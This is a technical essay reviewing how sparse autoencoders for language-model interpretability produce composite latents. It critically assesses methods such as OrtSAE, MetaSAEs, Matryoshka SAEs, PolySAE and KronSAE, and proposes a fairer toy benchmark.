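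Smith similarly distinguishes proving that something exists from guaranteeing that it doesn't. A latent for a worrying concept can be good evidence that a model represents the concept, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't.

### What a count of latents measures

The width of the dictionary is the most obvious count, but the researcher chooses it before training. The number of latents in use is more informative, but it still depends on that choice. One latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet became two in the next and eleven in the largest. It would be odd to conclude that the number of San Francisco features in the model depends on which dictionary is used. Peng and colleagues suspect that many latents in this area are composites that share a part for the region, although they did not test this on Claude.

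The number of latents therefore gives neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of features, since 10,000 latents can come from 40 features and the dictionary may have missed any number of rare features.

Discounting latents that hardly ever fire does not solve the problem. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, calculate a number of "effective features" from each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activation:

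$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$F$ equals the number of latents if they all have equal shares of the activation, and it falls when a few account for most of it. In toy models, $F$ closely tracked the true amount of superposition. It also stabilized as dictionaries grew, provided the sparsity penalty was suitable. But for the objects with four attributes, $F$ is 40 for a factored dictionary and 10,000 for a fully composite one.

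Such counts are safer for comparisons. For example, Bereska and colleagues used theirs to follow a network during training, and saw a sharp drop when it suddenly began to generalise. Such a comparison makes sense if composites inflate both counts by a similar amount. If the two networks or their inputs combine features differently, a change in the count could reflect a change in the composites.

A better count would first break composites into their parts, and Wattenberg and Viégas hope for a method that does this automatically. They point to a catalogue with one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for prepositions in general. In the simplest case, we can detect this repetition by counting the dimensions that the latents span. The 10,000 composite directions in the example span only 37. This test fails under superposition,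 because a wide dictionary for a model with 768 dimensions will usually span all 768 even if it contains no composites.

Until such a method exists, a count needs to be reported with the conditions used to obtain it. For example, Peng and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 131,072 latents, one for each of their embedding models. About 11,000 latents matched at a required activation correlation of 0.7, and about 27,000 matched at 0.5. Both figures are meaningful counts of matching latents at a stated threshold, but neither is the number of features the two models share.

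## Can training make dictionaries prefer the parts?

Ordinary SAE training favors sparse codes whether or not the network itself uses the units in them. Most attempts to prevent composites add a loss term that penalizes them, while others change how latents combine. Researchers have usually judged the results by the angles between decoder directions, but these angles can improve even when no composite separates into its parts.

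### Pushing decoder directions apart

If a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", the third has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others. In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till therefore proposed penalizing the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of decoder directions. This would also test whether the network's features are nearly perpendicular. If they are, the SAE should find features it had previously missed. If they are far from perpendicular, the penalty should make reconstruction much worse. Till warned that too strong a penalty could distort true features that happen to have similar directions.

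A commenter quickly tried a variant on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, and about one more latent was active per input.

The penalty failed in the toy model of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, where Anders and colleagues tried two versions. The first averaged the signed cosine similarities, and the SAEs learned the same diagonal directions as before. Rotating all four directions together doesn't change the angles between them, so no penalty on angles can favour the colour and shape axes over the diagonals.

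The second version used absolute values, and in some runs two latents collapsed onto the same direction. Suppose the other two latents are perpendicular to this pair. Each collapsed latent then has absolute similarities of 1, 0 and 0 with the other three, for a total of 1. To reach the unused direction, which is opposite the pair, a collapsed latent must pass through a position where all three absolute similarities are 0.71, for a total of 2.12. Completing the move doesn't reduce the original total of 1, because the absolute value penalises opposite directions as much as identical ones.

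Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, made the idea work on language models. Their penalty considers only each latent's nearest neighbour:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{j \neq i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Comparing all 65,536 latents at every step would be too slow, so the method randomly divides the dictionary into eight chunks and looks for neighbours only within each chunk. Any two latents share a chunk about once in eight steps. Because the formula keeps the sign of the cosine, the penalty falls as soon as two collapsed latents start to separate. This removes the trap in the toy model, although the penalty still doesn't distinguish axes from diagonals.

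To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a meta-SAE on each dictionary's decoder directions and recorded the share of variance it explained. The table gives their results for layer 20 of two models, with an L0 of 70.

| Model and measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B: variance of activations explained | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 2 2B: composition rate | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
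| Gemma 2 2B: absorption rate | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Llama 3 8B: variance of activations explained | 0.769 | 0.722 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3 8B: composition rate | 0.461 | 0.323 | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B: absorption rate | 0.148 | 0.022 | 0.070 |

The small loss in reconstruction suggests that nearly perpendicular directions can describe these activations almost as well as the ones an SAE normally learns. By Till's test, that counts in favour of the penalty. The drop in composition is also larger than it looks, because even unrelated directions could score about 0.25. The meta-SAEs were a quarter as wide as the dictionaries, so they could have copied a quarter of the directions.

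But a meta-SAE compresses a dictionary by finding what its directions have in common, which is what the penalty removes, so the penalty almost guarantees a lower score, whatever the latents mean. RAVEL is a more independent test. It changes one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city belongs to, and checks whether the others stay the same. Composites should make such edits harder, yet OrtSAE scored about the same as BatchTopK. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK at removing misleading cues, such as gender from a classifier of professions.

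Till also predicted that the penalty would reveal missing features. About 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.2, while only 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents lacked one in OrtSAE. Some of the new latents may be features that composites had crowded out. However, a meaningless direction would also lack a counterpart, because random directions in a space this large rarely come that close to any latent.

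The clearest example in the paper is a BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen", which is roughly the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. A queen is nearly always royal, so splitting this latent is closer to undoing absorption than to separating independent properties like colour and shape.

The penalty can also miss composites. "Blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle" are perpendicular to one another. If each colour usually comes with its own shape, these three latents cover most of the data and incur no penalty. The penalty affects a composite only if the dictionary also has one of its parts, or another composite that shares a part.

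SAEs may need outside help with composites that share a part. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) analyses a simplified SAE in which each latent uses one direction for both encoding and decoding. When two latents fire together, a training step pushes their directions towards right angles. "Blue square" and "blue circle" never fire for the same object, so they would not get this push.

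Pushing every pair of latents apart is crude, since the network itself may represent "apple" and "banana" with similar directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead aims for latents that are perpendicular across the levels of a hierarchy but can be similar within a level. Its SAE chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. *C²R* (2026) scales its penalty by the activation strength of similar latents, to avoid destroying rare features early in training. It reports further gains from combining this penalty with OrtSAE.

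### Penalising what a second SAE can rebuild

A sum of many parts may not be very close to any one of them, so comparing pairs of latents can miss it. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson instead penalises latents that a meta-SAE can rebuild. If $W_i$ is a decoder direction and $\hat{W}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty for that latent is

$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_i - \hat{W}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

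This is close to 1 when the reconstruction is good and close to 0 when it is poor. The main SAE's training loss is its usual loss plus the average of $p_i$, weighted by $\lambda_2$.

The two SAEs take turns training. For ten steps, the main SAE trains against a fixed meta-SAE, and this moves each decoder direction away from the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it. The meta-SAE then trains for five steps on the new directions. It has only 1,800 meta-latents for the main SAE's 20,480 latents, so it can't copy every direction.

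For a given reconstruction, the formula's push on a latent is strongest when the squared error is $\sigma^2/2$ and disappears when the error is zero. Oddly, this means that a composite the meta-SAE rebuilds perfectly gets no push, although real reconstructions are rarely that good.

Levinson trained SAEs on GPT-2 Large with nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$, and chose the one whose latents fired with the weakest correlations. The average size of the correlation between two latents was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary SAE. Automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a latent's description separates real examples from altered ones, rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. The joint SAE had the higher score in 51.6% of matched pairs of latents, so the typical latent barely changed.

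Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. When the SAE's output replaced the real activations, the language model's loss was 3.1% above normal, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

Joint training with the penalty switched off had no systematic effect, so the penalty caused the changes. But the results contradict Levinson's statement that the effect grows steadily with $\lambda_2$. At the highest weight, correlations were 2.6% to 3.8% stronger than in the ordinary SAE, and reconstruction was worse than at any lower weight.

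The results for Gemma 2 9B are weaker. Training had not fully converged, and the changes in correlation were small and mixed. Interpretability rose by 8.6% at the setting that had worked best for GPT-2 Large, but none of the other settings tried clearly helped.

These changes probably don't reflect fewer composites. In one of Levinson's examples, an ordinary latent for "too" is replaced by one for excess ("too hot") and one for addition ("me too"). In another, a latent for "let" splits into three, for suggestions, changes of topic and permission. Gemma's "cookies" latent splits into one for food and one for web tracking. These are different uses of the same word, and a given "too" has only one of them. Factoring "blue square" would instead produce two latents that fire together on the same object.

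Some of the new latents look more composite than the old ones. The description of the new latent for "too" in the sense of excess adds a context of regret, limitation or a negative outcome. Of the five latents that replaced the "too" and "let" latents, four had lower interpretability scores than the latent they replaced.

Weaker correlations are also poor evidence that a dictionary has separated the parts. With three equally common colours and three equally common shapes, and colour independent of shape, a dictionary of parts has six latents. Any two colours have a correlation of −0.5 because each excludes the other, and so do any two shapes. A colour and a shape have a correlation of zero, so the average size over the 15 pairs is 0.2. A composite dictionary has one latent for each of the nine combinations, and every pair has a correlation of −0.125, for an average size of 0.125. Replacing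 all the parts with composites would therefore lower Levinson's measure by 37.5%.

Levinson reports that the penalty mainly weakened *positive* correlations, but composite latents can also weaken them. If blue objects are often square, the "blue" and "square" latents often fire together. An SAE can remove that correlation by giving blue squares their own latent and keeping the other two off on blue squares.

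### Making small dictionaries work alone

Matryoshka SAEs favour general latents by requiring the first part of a dictionary to work without the rest. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The loss adds the reconstruction errors from the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary:

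$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. Suppose "punctuation" is among the first 2,048 and "comma" comes later. In an ordinary SAE, the "punctuation" latent can fall silent on commas because the "comma" latent supplies both directions. In a Matryoshka SAE, this would leave the smallest reconstruction without any punctuation, so the general latent has to keep firing.

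With 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Giving larger groups more weight in the loss recovered most of the lost performance but brought back some of the absorption.

Whether nesting also prevents composites of independent features depends on the size of the groups. Suppose the first group has room for six latents. Three colours and three shapes reconstruct all nine objects exactly, while six composites reconstruct only six of them, so reconstructing from the first group alone favours the parts. Composites in later groups would then not improve the reconstruction. But if the first group has room for nine latents, all nine composites fit, and they need only one active latent per object, so nesting doesn't favour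 the parts. Making the first group very small is also risky, because dictionaries that are too narrow mix correlated features.

Bussmann and colleagues used meta-SAEs to measure composition in dictionaries of up to 36,864 latents. At the largest size, the meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in Matryoshka decoder directions and 55% in BatchTopK ones. The gap grew with dictionary size, which is expected if BatchTopK uses spare latents for combinations. But reduced absorption could also explain the whole gap, since a "comma" direction that no longer includes "punctuation" has less in common with other directions. The paper's toy experiment doesn't separate the two explanations, because its features form a tree in which each child occurs only with its parent.

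The paper's appendix has a test closer to what is needed. The researchers applied several kinds of SAE to models trained only on chess or Othello, where the rules supply a list of features to look for. Matryoshka SAEs did no better than the others at matching these features or at reconstructing the board. Even this test involves a choice of units, since a feature such as "knight on f3" already combines a piece with a square.

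*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes a variant of the method that also considers how the network uses its activations. After each round of training, Martin-Linares and Ling estimate how much each latent in the smallest reconstruction affects the language model's next-word loss. They multiply the latent's activation by the loss's sensitivity to its direction, and keep the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total. They then fix the encoder directions of those latents and reset everything else before the next round. After seven rounds on Gemma 2 2B, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

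Reusing these latents in new dictionaries improved several benchmark scores. But the selection rule doesn't favour parts over combinations. A "blue square" latent affects the loss through both colour and shape, so it could easily rank above a latent for just blue or just square.

### Modelling combinations directly

An ordinary decoder can only add latents together. If a network has a genuine direction for a pair as well as directions for its parts, an ordinary SAE needs another latent for the pair. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let the decoder multiply latents instead. Leaving out a similar term for triples, the reconstruction is

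$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i\, a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j\, b_{ij}$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, $a_i$ is its usual direction, and $b_{ij}$ is a direction added only when latents $i$ and $j$ fire together. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, so the pair directions all come from a small shared set, typically of 64. For GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

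Their main example is "Starbucks", which activates a latent for "star" and another for "coffee" or "tea". The product of the two can supply a direction for the brand that neither latent provides alone. The interaction vector plays the same role for a blue square.

Across four language models, the best single latent for a concept classified it better in PolySAEs than in ordinary SAEs, with F1 about 8 percentage points higher on average. The gain was over 10 points on GPT-2 Small but less than 1 point for TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. PolySAEs had slightly higher reconstruction error in most cases, such as 0.55 compared with 0.52 for the TopK SAE on GPT-2 Small.

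Koromilas and colleagues argue that the products capture real composition because their strength barely correlates with how often two latents fire together (0.06). They compare this with a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE latents, but that high value is unsurprising because covariance depends directly on how often latents fire together. Random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero, so the result shows that the products don't merely count common pairs, but not that they match anything in the network.

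More direct evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how well each interaction matched the concept that its two latents suggest. About 12% of 70,000 pairs scored above 0.9. The steering experiment is less relevant than the paper's abstract implies. It doesn't test the interaction between latents, because it added only the two ordinary directions, $a_i + a_j$, and left out the pair direction $b_{ij}$. Steering with "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 name the Keystone pipeline, which suggests that the two latents are useful parts.

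PolySAE also leaves in place the original sparsity incentive to merge features. Its new decoder makes it possible to rebuild a genuine combination from its parts, but representing Starbucks as "star" and "coffee" still takes two active latents, while a single "Starbucks" latent takes one.

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) introduces KronSAE, which builds combinations into the encoder instead. KronSAE divides its detectors into groups and splits each group into two lists. Each latent combines one detector from each list, and fires at strength $\sqrt{uv}$ if the two detectors' values, $u$ and $v$, are both positive. With four detectors in each list, eight detectors produce 16 latents. This design cut the encoder's computation by more than 40%, while the variance explained fell by less than 1%.

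The detectors are harder to interpret than the latents they produce. One detector responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual ideas. Pairing it with a detector for regions gave a clear latent for geographical directions, and pairing it with one for spiritual concepts gave a latent for spirituality. Another pairing produced a latent for medical terms for steroids and hormones, which neither detector's description mentions. The detectors therefore look like an efficient code for the latents rather than the simpler features from which the network builds them. If they were simpler features, such as "blue", "red", "square" and "circle", the design would show how each composite was made.

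### What a fair test needs

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from scores that reward only separation between latents. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, measures composition by nearest-neighbour similarity, as Bussmann and colleagues did. A dictionary of meaningless but perpendicular directions would score very well on this measure. A dictionary would also score better if it broke up a combination the network really uses.

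Toy models avoid this problem only if their structure doesn't favour the method being tested. The Matryoshka experiment used a tree of general and specific features, the structure that best suits nested dictionaries. Kurochkin and colleagues likewise tested KronSAE on features correlated in blocks, and said they expected its design to match that structure.

A better test would start with a network that represents, say, ten colours and ten shapes. For 90 of the 100 colour-shape pairs, the network would only add a colour direction to a shape direction. For the other ten, an earlier layer would also compute a separate direction for the pair, which a later layer would use. Some of the 90 ordinary pairs should be as common as those ten, because otherwise an SAE could pass by learning a latent for every common pair.

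The score then has to count how many parts have their own latent, how many genuine combinations have one, and how many ordinary pairs the dictionary does not merge.

| Dictionary | Parts found | Genuine combinations found | Ordinary pairs left unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts only | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| All 100 pairs, no parts | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Parts and genuine combinations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

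Averaging the columns would give the first dictionary 67% even though it misses every genuine combination. Scoring each dictionary by its lowest column would give the first two zero. For a PolySAE, a pair direction should count as finding a combination, since the method isn't supposed to need a separate latent for it.

Matching should depend on when a latent fires as well as on its direction, because a "blue" latent that doesn't fire on blue squares has the right direction but is not a latent for blue. The features should also vary in frequency, with some rare enough to compete with common pairs for a place in the dictionary, which would finally test Till's original worry. Reconstruction error shouldn't decide the ranking, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with too low an L0 can have lower reconstruction error than the correct dictionary by mixing features.

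Trained networks could also supply parts of the test. In the small transformer that looks up facts, the address of each fact is almost exactly the sum of an entity vector and a relation vector, so a latent that fires for an entity only with certain relations is a mistake. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit, the latents for particular pairs of final digits are necessary, and a method that removed them would make the opposite mistake.
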